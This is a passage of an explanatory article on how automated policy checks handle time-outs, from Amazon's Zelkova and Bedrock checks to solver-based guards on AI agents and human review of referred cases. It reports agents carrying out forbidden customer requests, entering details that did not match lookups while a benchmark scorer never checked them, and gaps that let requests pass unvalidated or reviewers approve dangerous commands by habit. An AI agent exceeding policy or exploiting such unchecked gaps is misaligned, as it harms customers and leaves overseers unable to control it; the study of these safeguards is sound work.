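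On 3,819 requests from one of Amazon's security tools, the new verifier took about 100 milliseconds longer on average than the tool's earlier, improvised combination of Zelkova checks. Both gave identical results, but the team switched to the new verifier, partly because Barnett and colleagues had tested the new model against the real engine. The model and the engine agreed on all of about 1,500 test cases. A third program, written from Amazon's public documentation, missed two unusual cases, and Amazon corrected the documentation.

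Another Amazon tool uses the verifier before changing organisation-wide rules. It checks that the change won't grant forbidden access and won't remove access that applications need. If either check times out, the tool can leave the old rules in force, which is a good default unless those rules are causing harm.

### What people decide in Access Analyzer

Amazon also involves people, but mostly for questions the solver has already settled. Its IAM Access Analyzer lists outsiders who can reach a customer's data, such as "anybody in organisation o-2", and one of the customer's employees marks each entry as intended or as a risk.

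Amazon chose this arrangement because customers rarely write down in advance what access is acceptable. A formula can show that the organisation has access, but not whether the customer wanted it to, which a person can often tell in a few seconds. This seems a better use of people than asking them to finish analysing a policy whose consequences were too complicated for four solvers.

### Checking what a language model tells customers

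In August 2025, Amazon made a different kind of check generally available in Bedrock, its service for companies that build products on language models (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). These checks compare a model's answer with a company's written rules, such as its policy on parental leave.

Amazon doesn't date its documentation pages and revises them often. In the version online in June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps:

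1. **Translation.** Several language models separately turn the question and the answer into logic. The premises might be "full-time" and "18 months of service", and the claim "eligible for parental leave".
2. **Validation.** SMT solvers compare the claim with the company's rules, which language models have extracted from a document such as a staff handbook.

The service uses the share of models whose translations mean the same thing as a confidence score. If the score falls below the company's threshold, the service reports an ambiguity. Agreement is useful evidence that a translation is correct, but the models can all make the same mistake.

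There are seven possible results:

| Result | Meaning | What Amazon recommends |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises imply the claim | Show the answer and keep a record |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules | Rewrite the answer, and block it if that keeps failing |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim is true under some conditions and false under others | Add the missing conditions or ask the user |
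| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or the rules contradict each other | Ask the user to clarify, then check the rules |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagreed about the meaning | Ask the user to clarify |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeded the service's processing limits | Split the input, or say that the answer could not be verified |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matched nothing in the rules | If all of it is off-topic, show the answer without this check or use another filter |

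Only TOO_COMPLEX corresponds to a time-out. SATISFIABLE is a resolved case, because the solver has found one situation in which the claim holds and another in which it fails, as with the hospital robot's drug. IMPOSSIBLE protects against contradictory rules, which could be used to prove anything.

Small differences in translation can change the result. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, in a version from September 2025, gives the example of a rule that employees with at least a year's service get parental leave. If the model's answer is that somebody with three months' service qualifies, the result is INVALID. That is correct if the extracted rule makes a year's service a requirement. If the rule only makes a year's service enough to qualify, the answer doesn't contradict it, and the solver should return SATISFIABLE.

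### TOO_COMPLEX and the missing place in the order

Amazon's definitions of TOO_COMPLEX have varied. The September 2025 page defines it as input that contains too much information for the service to process "within its latency limits". AWS's reference page for programmers, *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, gives the same definition. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, online in August 2026, refers to processing capacity instead. None of these definitions includes a number of seconds. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, online in October 2026, warns that rules with exponents or irrational numbers might make a check "timeout or return TOO_COMPLEX". An application should therefore be able to handle checks that never return a result as well as those that return TOO_COMPLEX.

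Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks only report their findings. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* (August 2026 version) says that the checks run in "detect mode" and that the customer's application determines what happens next. Whether a check is fail-open or fail-closed therefore depends on the customer's code.

That code has to combine several results, because one answer can contain several claims. According to the page, programmers should use the worst result, ranked from worst to best as ambiguous, impossible, invalid, satisfiable and valid. TOO_COMPLEX isn't on the list. Code that followed the list literally and ignored any other result would treat an answer with one VALID claim and one TOO_COMPLEX claim as valid, and the customer would see an unchecked claim.

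The sample code on the same page is safer. It ranks TOO_COMPLEX, and any result it doesn't recognise, as tied for worst. But it also ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as better than VALID, so if the service finds half of an answer valid and can't translate the other half, the overall result is "valid". Elsewhere in its documentation, Amazon advises treating untranslated text as a warning sign. In one example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might find this valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine.

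Amazon's first recommendation for TOO_COMPLEX, splitting the input, can change what gets checked. If one paragraph of an answer contains the claim that an employee works part-time and another the claim that the employee qualifies for leave, separate checks may miss the conflict, as with Ace's two policies. Repeating the relevant premises with every part would be safer, although it makes each part longer. The other recommendation, telling the user that the answer could not be verified, is honest and simple. For a question about parental leave, a company could add the name of someone in its personnel department, but Amazon's recommendations don't include a referral to staff.

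For other results, Amazon suggests asking a person, usually the user. This works well for missing facts, such as how long somebody has worked at the company, but less well when the user wants a particular answer and the questions reveal which facts would produce it. Users may also not reply, and Amazon's sample chatbot has its own time limit for replies, after which it continues without one.

Amazon also suggests having the language model rewrite a failed answer and checking it again, usually with a limit of two to five rounds. In one place on the page, Amazon recommends blocking an answer that is still invalid after the last round, but in another it allows the application to show the best attempt with a warning.

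A more serious gap can let every answer through unchecked, even if a company handles TOO_COMPLEX results correctly. Two of the three ways of calling the service require the programmer to mark the text that needs checking. If the marks are missing, the request succeeds without an error, but the logical check never runs. The only sign is a usage counter that stays at zero. AWS warns that a misconfigured request "can silently go unvalidated" and advises programmers to look at the counter.

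### Linux programs and chip designs

Linux applies a strict fail-closed check to eBPF programs, which are small programs that administrators can load into the core of the operating system to filter network traffic or monitor the computer. A faulty eBPF program could crash the machine, so a verifier first traces the paths the program could take and checks that it uses only permitted memory and always ends. The verifier can process at most one million instructions across all the paths it traces. If it reaches that limit, Linux refuses to load the program.

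As with other step limits, the verdict doesn't depend on how busy the computer is, but it can differ between versions of Linux because developers keep changing how the verifier traces paths. The unresolved case goes back to the programmer, who can simplify the program and try again. This is an unusually good form of referral because the programmer understands the program and normally has time to change it.

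However, refusing a program isn't always safe for the rest of the system. If the program is a network filter, the computer may start without it and let all traffic through, so a check that fails closed for the core of the system can fail open for the network.

Chip designers have more time, since a check can run overnight or for days before manufacturing begins. Their tools report that a property always holds, that it can fail, or that the result is inconclusive. An inconclusive result often includes a partial guarantee, such as that the property holds for the first 80 clock cycles. An engineer then decides whether to accept that guarantee, split the property into easier ones, or test the design by simulation.

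Whalen (2023), in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, distinguishes Amazon's "real-time" security queries from its large queries about code and hardware, which are at the limits of what current solvers can do.

### What Amazon's figures leave out

Nearly all the evidence about Zelkova and the Bedrock checks comes from Amazon. Its researchers publish a lot by industry standards, including failures such as the cvc5 upgrade. But they choose what to measure, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements on customers' private policies.

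It is hard to tell from the published speeds how often checks time out. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer answers half of its requests within 182 milliseconds and 99% within 349 milliseconds. It handles about two million requests a week, so around 20,000 a week take longer than that, and the percentiles don't show whether those take half a second or never finish. The cvc5 test results were published as graphs, without a count of the new time-outs. Even a count wouldn't have given the overall rate, because the test left out the quickest queries.

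Large totals are no better as evidence. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion calls a day to cvc5 alone. If one call in 100,000 timed out, there would be 10,000 timeouts a day. Many would do no harm, because another solver in the portfolio may have settled the query, but the total doesn't show how many.

For the Bedrock checks, Amazon advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. That is a best case, and it doesn't measure how well the checks catch wrong answers. It also doesn't show how often the result is TOO_COMPLEX, or what customers' applications do then. A hospital would find it most useful to know how many people a time-out had wrongly locked out, for how long, and who restored their access, but Amazon doesn't report this in its publications on these services.

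### Four kinds of failure

These services and the Clang analyser show four ways a time limit or a missing verdict can cause problems, though the evidence for them differs. Clang's developers saw results change in ordinary use, whereas Amazon found its changed verdicts in tests before release and has described the lock-outs as a consequence it wanted to avoid.

| Failure | Example | Who is likely to notice |
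|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | A private bucket counts as public after a time-out | The person refused, almost at once |
| Unchecked passage | A Bedrock request without the required marks succeeds | Possibly nobody |
| Changed verdict after an update | cvc5 times out on a query that CVC4 had settled | A customer who has changed nothing |
| Time-outs arriving together | About 500 slow queries in one group in Clang | Everybody waiting for the same system |

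People complain when a service wrongly refuses a request, but not when an answer or action goes through unchecked and looks fine. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about checks that are too strict, and may be tempted to loosen them. The operator has to look for the unchecked cases, for example by sending test requests that should fail and counting how many checks actually ran.

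Time-outs are hardest for a system that refers cases to people when many arrive at once. In an invented example, a service checks a million policies and one in 100,000 times out, which leaves ten cases that two employees can easily review. But if customers copied 2% of the policies from a template that a new solver version can't handle, the service suddenly has 20,000 unresolved cases, all of them locked. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take more than 3,300 hours. Hostile users may also write hard queries to exhaust the solvers or the reviewers.

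Reviewing such cases one by one would be pointless, because they have a single cause. The operator needs an alarm that goes off when time-outs rise sharply and a quick way to restore the previous solver. Releasing an update to a small share of customers first also helps. If 1% of the customers in this example had received the new version, about 200 policies would have locked instead of 20,000, which is still bad for those customers but enough to reveal the problem. A hospital with several robots could update one first, on a weekday morning when a pharmacist is on duty.

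## Benchmark tests of logical checks on AI agents

Amazon's Bedrock checks examine a language model's answers to customers, but companies increasingly let models take actions too. An AI agent here is a language model that can call programs, known as tools, to look up an order, issue a refund or book a flight. The model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and its arguments (such as an order number), and other software carries it out.

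A check between the model and its tools can stop a bad call before it has any effect. Tool calls also have a fixed format, so a solver can evaluate most of them without anyone translating English first. Including the policy in the model's instructions is less reliable. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer asked for a credit card purchase to be refunded to PayPal, the model tried to do it.

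### From a shop's policy to a solver query

Whether a call is allowed often depends on earlier calls. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm who the customer is before doing anything else, so looking up an order is fine after that step and forbidden before it. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, has a small language for such rules and translates them into first-order logic. Slightly simplified, this rule becomes

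$$\forall t\,\bigl[\text{lookup}(o) \text{ at } t \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t:\ \text{identify}(u) \text{ at } t' \,\land\, u \text{ owns } o\bigr].$$

In words, if the agent looks up order $o$ at step $t$, it must have identified the order's owner at some earlier step. Agent-C then handles each call as follows:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C fetches any facts that the rules need from the shop's records, such as who owns the order.
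3. It adds the call to the list of earlier calls and asks the SMT solver Z3 whether some continuation of the list would satisfy every rule.
4. If Z3 finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model has to write another.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message and the conversation goes on.

The query is about continuations because the agent can still fulfil some rules later. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close a file after opening it, an agent that has only opened the file hasn't broken the rule yet.

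Each check has a limit of two minutes. Agent-C is fail-closed, since it allows a call only if Z3 returns "satisfiable" and so blocks a call whose check times out, just as it blocks a violation. But first-order logic is only semi-decidable, so a search for a contradiction may never end if there is none. Since only forbidden calls contradict the rules, the calls most at risk of an endless search are ones the agent should have been able to make.

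This may rarely matter in practice, because the list of calls is short and the rules are simple. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many checks timed out, but their timings allow a rough estimate. With one mid-sized model, tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without any checks. Even if two-minute time-outs had taken up all of the extra 147 seconds, they would have averaged little more than one per task, and some of that time certainly went on rewriting rejected calls.

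Agent-C also uses Z3 to check whether the conversation may end, since the agent may still have a required call to make. Unless Z3 confirms this, the session ends with an error status. Refusing a call wouldn't help, because the problem is one the agent never made.

### Perfect compliance and unfinished tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a standard set of customer service problems in which another language model plays the customer. They added 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Agents with Agent-C followed the policy in every task. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks and 70% of the ordinary airline tasks. It carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the added retail tasks.

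The 100% follows almost directly from the design, provided that somebody has encoded the policy correctly. A system that rejected every call would also never make a forbidden one, so the share of tasks that the agent completed within the policy is more informative. With Agent-C, this share rose on ordinary retail tasks from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 25.5% to 53.3% for the much weaker Qwen3-32B. On airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 43.5% with Agent-C, compared with 42.0% without it.

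### Blocking a call and suggesting another

An agent that is told only that its call was wrong may not find a correct one. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks for a business-class flight that the company's travel manual doesn't allow. AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of those the agent never booked any flight. In another task, a language model acting as judge rejected 50 calls in a row for the same mistaken reason.

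MENTOR, which dates from October 2026, therefore suggests a permitted call whenever it blocks one. Most of the logical work happens before the agent starts. One language model translates the manual into formal rules, while another writes sample sequences of calls and marks each as allowed or forbidden. A program compares the rules' verdicts with these marks, and the models revise whichever is wrong. There are two kinds of rule:

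- **Rules about order** use linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". An example is "no booking until the agent has checked the distance".
- **Rules about arguments** restrict the values in a call. An example is "business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left".

A program then turns the rules about order into a finite graph. Each point represents what the agent has done and what it still has to do, and the program marks which tools are forbidden there and which would make progress. During a task, MENTOR looks up the current point and checks the arguments. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. It also prevents the agent from finishing until all required steps are done.

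This design leaves little for a time limit to interrupt. Looking up a point in a finite graph always ends, and so does checking an argument whose value is already known. Z3 mainly searches for permitted values that MENTOR can suggest. Anand and colleagues give no time limit for Z3 and no rule for an "unknown" answer. Judging by their description, a time-out would probably deprive the agent of a suggestion but not let a forbidden call through.

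A missing answer can do more harm at an earlier stage, when a language model labels the replies of tools that answer in ordinary English. The model may label a reply "under 500 km", for example, or give it no label. The travel manual forbids flights under 500 km, but the formal rule forbids a flight only after a reply gets that label, so the flight can go ahead if the reply has no label. The rule would be fail-closed if it permitted flights only after a reply labelled "500 km or more".

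### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five runs. These are some of the results when MENTOR gave its advice as text:

| Agent | Tasks | Without checks | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 in company operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57 in online retail | 21% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 in online retail | 23% | 26% |
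| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 51 in banking | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) | 51 in banking | 82% | 90% |

The gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 in retail is well within the margin of error, but most of the other gains are large. Weak models sometimes didn't follow MENTOR's advice. In one simulated task, Llama 3.1 had to give a patient with low magnesium a suitable food. MENTOR's advice was to check the inventory first, but the model kept trying to give milk, and the patient went untreated. A version of MENTOR that acts on the model's choice of words, making forbidden calls impossible to write and useful ones more likely, solved this task.

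The result depends heavily on the language models around the solver. On one set of tasks, an agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but on only 2% to 7% when small untrained models did it, which is worse than with no checks at all. The quality of the translated rules mattered too. On the operations tasks, the same agent scored 64% with rules from Claude Opus 5 and 34% with rules from a Claude Sonnet model. Kamath and colleagues found that rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 did exactly as well as their own, but they had given the model a worked example and a list of the facts it could use.

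MENTOR adds little time to each call. For Llama 3.1 in the operations tasks, a call took 0.73 seconds on average with MENTOR and 0.59 without it, including the time the model spent writing. The published times don't show how much of that time Z3 used. Agents also make more calls with MENTOR, partly because it stops them from giving up early. In retail, the small model Gemma 4 went from 2.6 calls per task to 5.2, so the total time per task rose from about 2 seconds to 5.

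Anand and colleagues also found a fault in another benchmark, SOP-Bench, that is relevant to all such scores. In its patient registration tasks, an agent has to look up details such as the patient's insurance status and enter them, but the scoring program never reads the entries. For one unchecked agent, 68% of the runs counted as successes contained details that didn't match the lookups, compared with none for MENTOR's text version.

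### Retry budgets and search budgets

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardianAgentBench, a benchmark of 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. It also presents a system that checks each call an agent proposes for wrong arguments, skipped steps and needless repetition. This system makes more provision for failure than the other two. If a call fails the checks, the agent gets an explanation and may try again, up to twice. If the last attempt also fails, the system blocks the call permanently, alerts a person and gives them the full history of the interaction and all the feedback.

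Naik and colleagues describe the checks as rule-based, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes the decisions, and there is no solver. They tested the checks on an agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 151 tasks that it had failed without them, it now completed 30, and of the 429 that it had passed, it now failed 2. That raises its success rate from 74% to 79%. The results don't show how many of the remaining failures ended in an alert, so they can't tell a designer how many cases people would receive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the tasks and graded the answers, and checks that share a grader's blind spots will look better than they are. (In a sample of 60 cases, the grader agreed with people on 56.)

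The limit of two retries works differently from a prover's time limit. A time limit restricts the work on one fixed question, so when it runs out, nobody knows whether the action is allowed, though more time might settle it. A retry limit restricts how many different calls the agent may propose, each with its own check. When the retries run out, the system may have a clear verdict on every call but still lack an acceptable proposal. A pharmacist who receives the case needs to know which of these happened, because a time-out leaves them to decide whether the original action is allowed, while three refusals leave them to find another way to help the patient.

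Agent-C has both budgets, and they can interact badly. Suppose the hospital robot proposes the prescribed dose of 10 milligrams and the check times out. If the system treats this as a violation and asks for another call, the robot might propose 5 milligrams, which the solver quickly approves. The patient then gets half the prescribed dose, even though the solver made no mistakes. Repeated attempts can also take too long. Three attempts at two minutes each take six minutes, far more than the 20 seconds available for the infusion pump.

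Retries also carry more risk when the check itself can be wrong. Suppose a language model wrongly approves 5% of bad calls, and an agent makes three bad proposals. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.$$

With a sound solver and correct rules, the chance is zero however often the agent tries.

### Asking as a separate answer

Whether an agent should make a call sometimes depends on what the user wants. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to classify each proposed call as one to execute, ask the user about, or refuse. It should ask if, for example, a payment has no amount, two files have the same name, or the action is authorised but has large, irreversible effects. When it asks, it also writes the question. It should refuse actions such as leaking data or destroying audit records, whatever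 the user wants.

Safety Sentry uses no prover or solver. It assigns a probability to each of the three answers and refuses if "refuse" is the most likely. Otherwise it compares the other two:

$$q = \frac{P(\text{execute})}{P(\text{execute}) + P(\text{ask})}.$$

Safety Sentry executes the call if $q$ is at least a threshold that the operator sets, and otherwise asks. With probabilities of 0.6 for "execute", 0.3 for "ask" and 0.1 for "refuse", $q$ is 0.67. Safety Sentry would then ask at the threshold of 0.68 used in the main results, but execute the call at a threshold of 0.5. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

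On 1,436 test cases, Safety Sentry asked the user in 5.05% of the cases where it should have executed the call, and executed the call without asking in 4.96% of the cases where it should have asked. Claude Opus 4.7, the general model with the highest overall accuracy, had rates of 13.5% and 14.8%, though it hadn't been trained on cases labelled in the same way. Safety Sentry did worse on an email service that wasn't in its training data, with rates of 16.49% for needless questions and 7.69% for missed ones. That test had only 198 cases, and the rate of missed questions is based on only a few of them.

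Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.68 using the test cases themselves, which usually makes results look better than they are. When they chose it on other data instead, they got 0.65 and very similar error rates on the main test, so reusing the test cases doesn't seem to have mattered much.

Even a 5% rate can produce many needless questions. About a third of the test cases called for a question, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. Suppose 950 of 1,000 calls are routine and 50 need a question. At the main test's rates, Safety Sentry would ask roughly 48 needless questions and miss 2 or 3 necessary ones, so about half its questions would be needless. At the email service's rates, it would ask 157 needless questions, more than three for every necessary one. Chen and colleagues warn that routine interruptions train people to approve requests by habit.

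Safety Sentry took an average of 1.57 seconds to check a call, while the agent took 3.75 seconds to produce one. Because Safety Sentry doesn't search for a proof, it has no search that could run forever, but its "execute" decision is only a prediction.

### What reaches a person

| System | Prover or solver | What counts as unresolved | What happens then | The person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
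| Agent-C | Z3, for every call | Nothing separate; a time-out counts as a violation | The agent tries another call, then gets an error message | Simulated by a language model |
| MENTOR | Z3, mainly to suggest arguments | No rule given for "unknown" | Not specified | None in the design |
| GuardianAgentBench's checks | None | A call that still fails after two retries | The system blocks it and alerts a person | Assumed |
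| Safety Sentry | None | A call whose target, authority or purpose is unclear | It asks the user a question | Assumed |

Only Agent-C and MENTOR could leave a case unresolved because a search ran out of time, and neither refers such a case to a person. The two systems that do involve people have no solver and involve them for other reasons. None of the four tests measured whether a real person decided correctly. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, the agent sometimes transferred a customer to a human colleague, but no colleague existed. A language model also played the customer who confirmed each purchase or cancellation. For Safety Sentry, two language models and the researchers determined when a question was necessary, and nobody had to answer one.

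In most of the tests, MENTOR stopped enforcing unfinished steps after 25 calls and let the agent end the task, which can leave work undone without anyone knowing. This limit keeps an agent from running forever, but in a hospital a required step might be telling a nurse that a drug is missing, and someone should be told if that doesn't happen.

A hospital could combine parts of these designs. It could let the robot retry after a refusal, since there is a broken rule to explain, and refer a time-out directly to a person with the original request unchanged. GuardianAgentBench's full history would help a pharmacist who has ten minutes, but a nurse with 25 seconds would do better with a single question like those Safety Sentry writes, with the history available if time allows.

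## How quickly and how well people decide the cases they receive

The tests of AI agents only simulated people's decisions, but researchers have measured real people in similar positions, such as drivers taking over from an automated car, doctors reading a program's advice and programmers approving an agent's commands. None of these experiments used cases that a prover had failed to settle, so they apply to referral only by analogy.

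### Drivers who have to take over

An automated car that reaches a situation it can't handle may ask the driver to take over. Researchers measure the time from that request, or from the event that makes it necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, covering 4,556 participants. The mean times in 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from a study in which the car counted down from 60 seconds.

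To find out what makes drivers slower or faster, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Difference between the two conditions | Average change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Driver reading or watching something, with hands free | +0.29 s |
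| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or a vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sounds and vibrations each come from five or fewer studies. A handheld device probably has such a large effect because drivers take longer to move their hands back to the wheel than to notice and understand the request. Listening to something or doing mental arithmetic had no clear effect. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a separate meta-analysis of 42 papers, also divides distraction into visual, auditory, motor and mental kinds. A hospital could use the same division, since a nurse changing a dressing has both hands and eyes occupied.

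Drivers with more time take longer, which isn't necessarily bad, because many of them use the time to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position. In several studies that gave drivers little time, they responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that response times measured in a relaxed drill will hold in an emergency, or the other way round.

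Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the rest used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. A bigger problem for the comparison is that a driver can usually see what is wrong by looking at the road, whereas a nurse has to read about the case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians spent about nine minutes on each written case. The nurse's 25 seconds in the infusion pump example would be enough only for a very simple question.

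### Slow responses and deadlines

A deadline depends more on the slowest responses than on the mean, and response times have a long tail. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.123 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both.

That ratio allows a rough estimate of the tail. Suppose the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed curve in which the logarithm of the time has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

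$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1.123, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{2 \ln 1.123} \approx 0.48.$$

For drivers with a mean response time of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.4 seconds. One driver in 20 takes more than 5.3 seconds, one in 100 more than 7.4, and one in 1,000 more than 10.7. If a nurse's response times had a distribution of the same shape and a mean of 10 seconds, about 1.6% would exceed 25 seconds.

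The slowest responses are probably slower than the reported times suggest, because in some experiments a few drivers never reacted and the researchers left them out, having no time to average. A hospital should count an unanswered call as a late response. Zhang and colleagues say that crashes may depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data can't show how much time is safe. In earlier reviews they cite, researchers judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate.

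They also found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean time and its standard deviation, so anything that slows people down on average also tends to make their times less predictable.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a strict way to measure it. The person decides alone, then sees the machine's advice, and the researcher counts how often a right answer changes to a wrong one.

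Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
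|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are large, but the researchers had made up the product, and radiologists might learn to distrust a real one that was wrong 30% of the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another simulated study, in which 223 health professionals did much better with correct advice than with none, and significantly worse with incorrect advice.

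People can also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice, and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The physicians in the 2024 trial may also have rejected correct advice. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group.

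How well people decide seems to depend a lot on how hard the advice is to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer more when an output is difficult to verify. It adds that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

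An unresolved case has one advantage here, because the prover hasn't reached a verdict for the person to follow. A designer can easily lose this advantage by having the robot display "68% likely to be permitted" or an approval button larger than the refusal button, since either gives the nurse an answer to agree with. It seems safer to show the facts and the open question without an estimate, at least until the person has made a first decision.

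### Alert overload in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact badly with another, hospital software shows an alert, which the doctor can follow or override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of these alerts, with rates from 49% to 96% depending on the healthcare system.

Many of these alerts are useless. The same review describes a large academic medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, reducing the number of alerts by 75%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that if such a system is left in place, overriding alerts becomes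 a habit and people miss the ones that could prevent harm.

But a high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists other reasons for an override, such as a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers more specific alerts, which warn that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, but acceptance was 96% in emergency care and only 43% in rheumatology.

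Nearly all the overrides were for patients who had a record of using these painkillers. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts for those patients and 912 of 949 (96%) for everybody else. They seem more likely to have judged that the patient had tolerated the drug before than to have dismissed the alerts without thinking, though this doesn't show that their judgement was right.

The number of alerts may matter as well as their quality. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those with fewer than ten. The nurses reported their own vigilance, and busy wards may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't establish a safe limit. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in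 Hospitals* notes that researchers still measure alert fatigue inconsistently. Even so, a nurse who received 40 unresolved cases a day from a robot would be well above the level at which those nurses reported less vigilance, before counting alerts from other systems.

A doctor loses nothing by ignoring a useless warning, but a nurse who habitually approves the robot's requests would turn a fail-closed system into a fail-open one.

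### Approval by habit

Programming agents provide a more direct comparison because they stop and wait for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

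To test for this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

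An automated check, itself based on a language model, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The results overlap as follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked the command** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed the command** | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most for referral. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, the testers stopped only 6, or about 5%. These testers would therefore have added very little as a second check. However, they had been answering requests about everything, and someone who saw only a few unusual cases might pay more attention. The early refusal rate of 17% suggests that fewer requests would help, though not nearly enough.

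There are some reasons to discount the experiment. Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these to explain fully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

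The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans may need changes more often than commands do. A plan also gives the user a real choice about something they understand and care about, before any work has started. Similarly, a nurse is more likely to think about "This patient had the same drug two hours ago. Should I give another dose?" than about a request to confirm an authorisation number.

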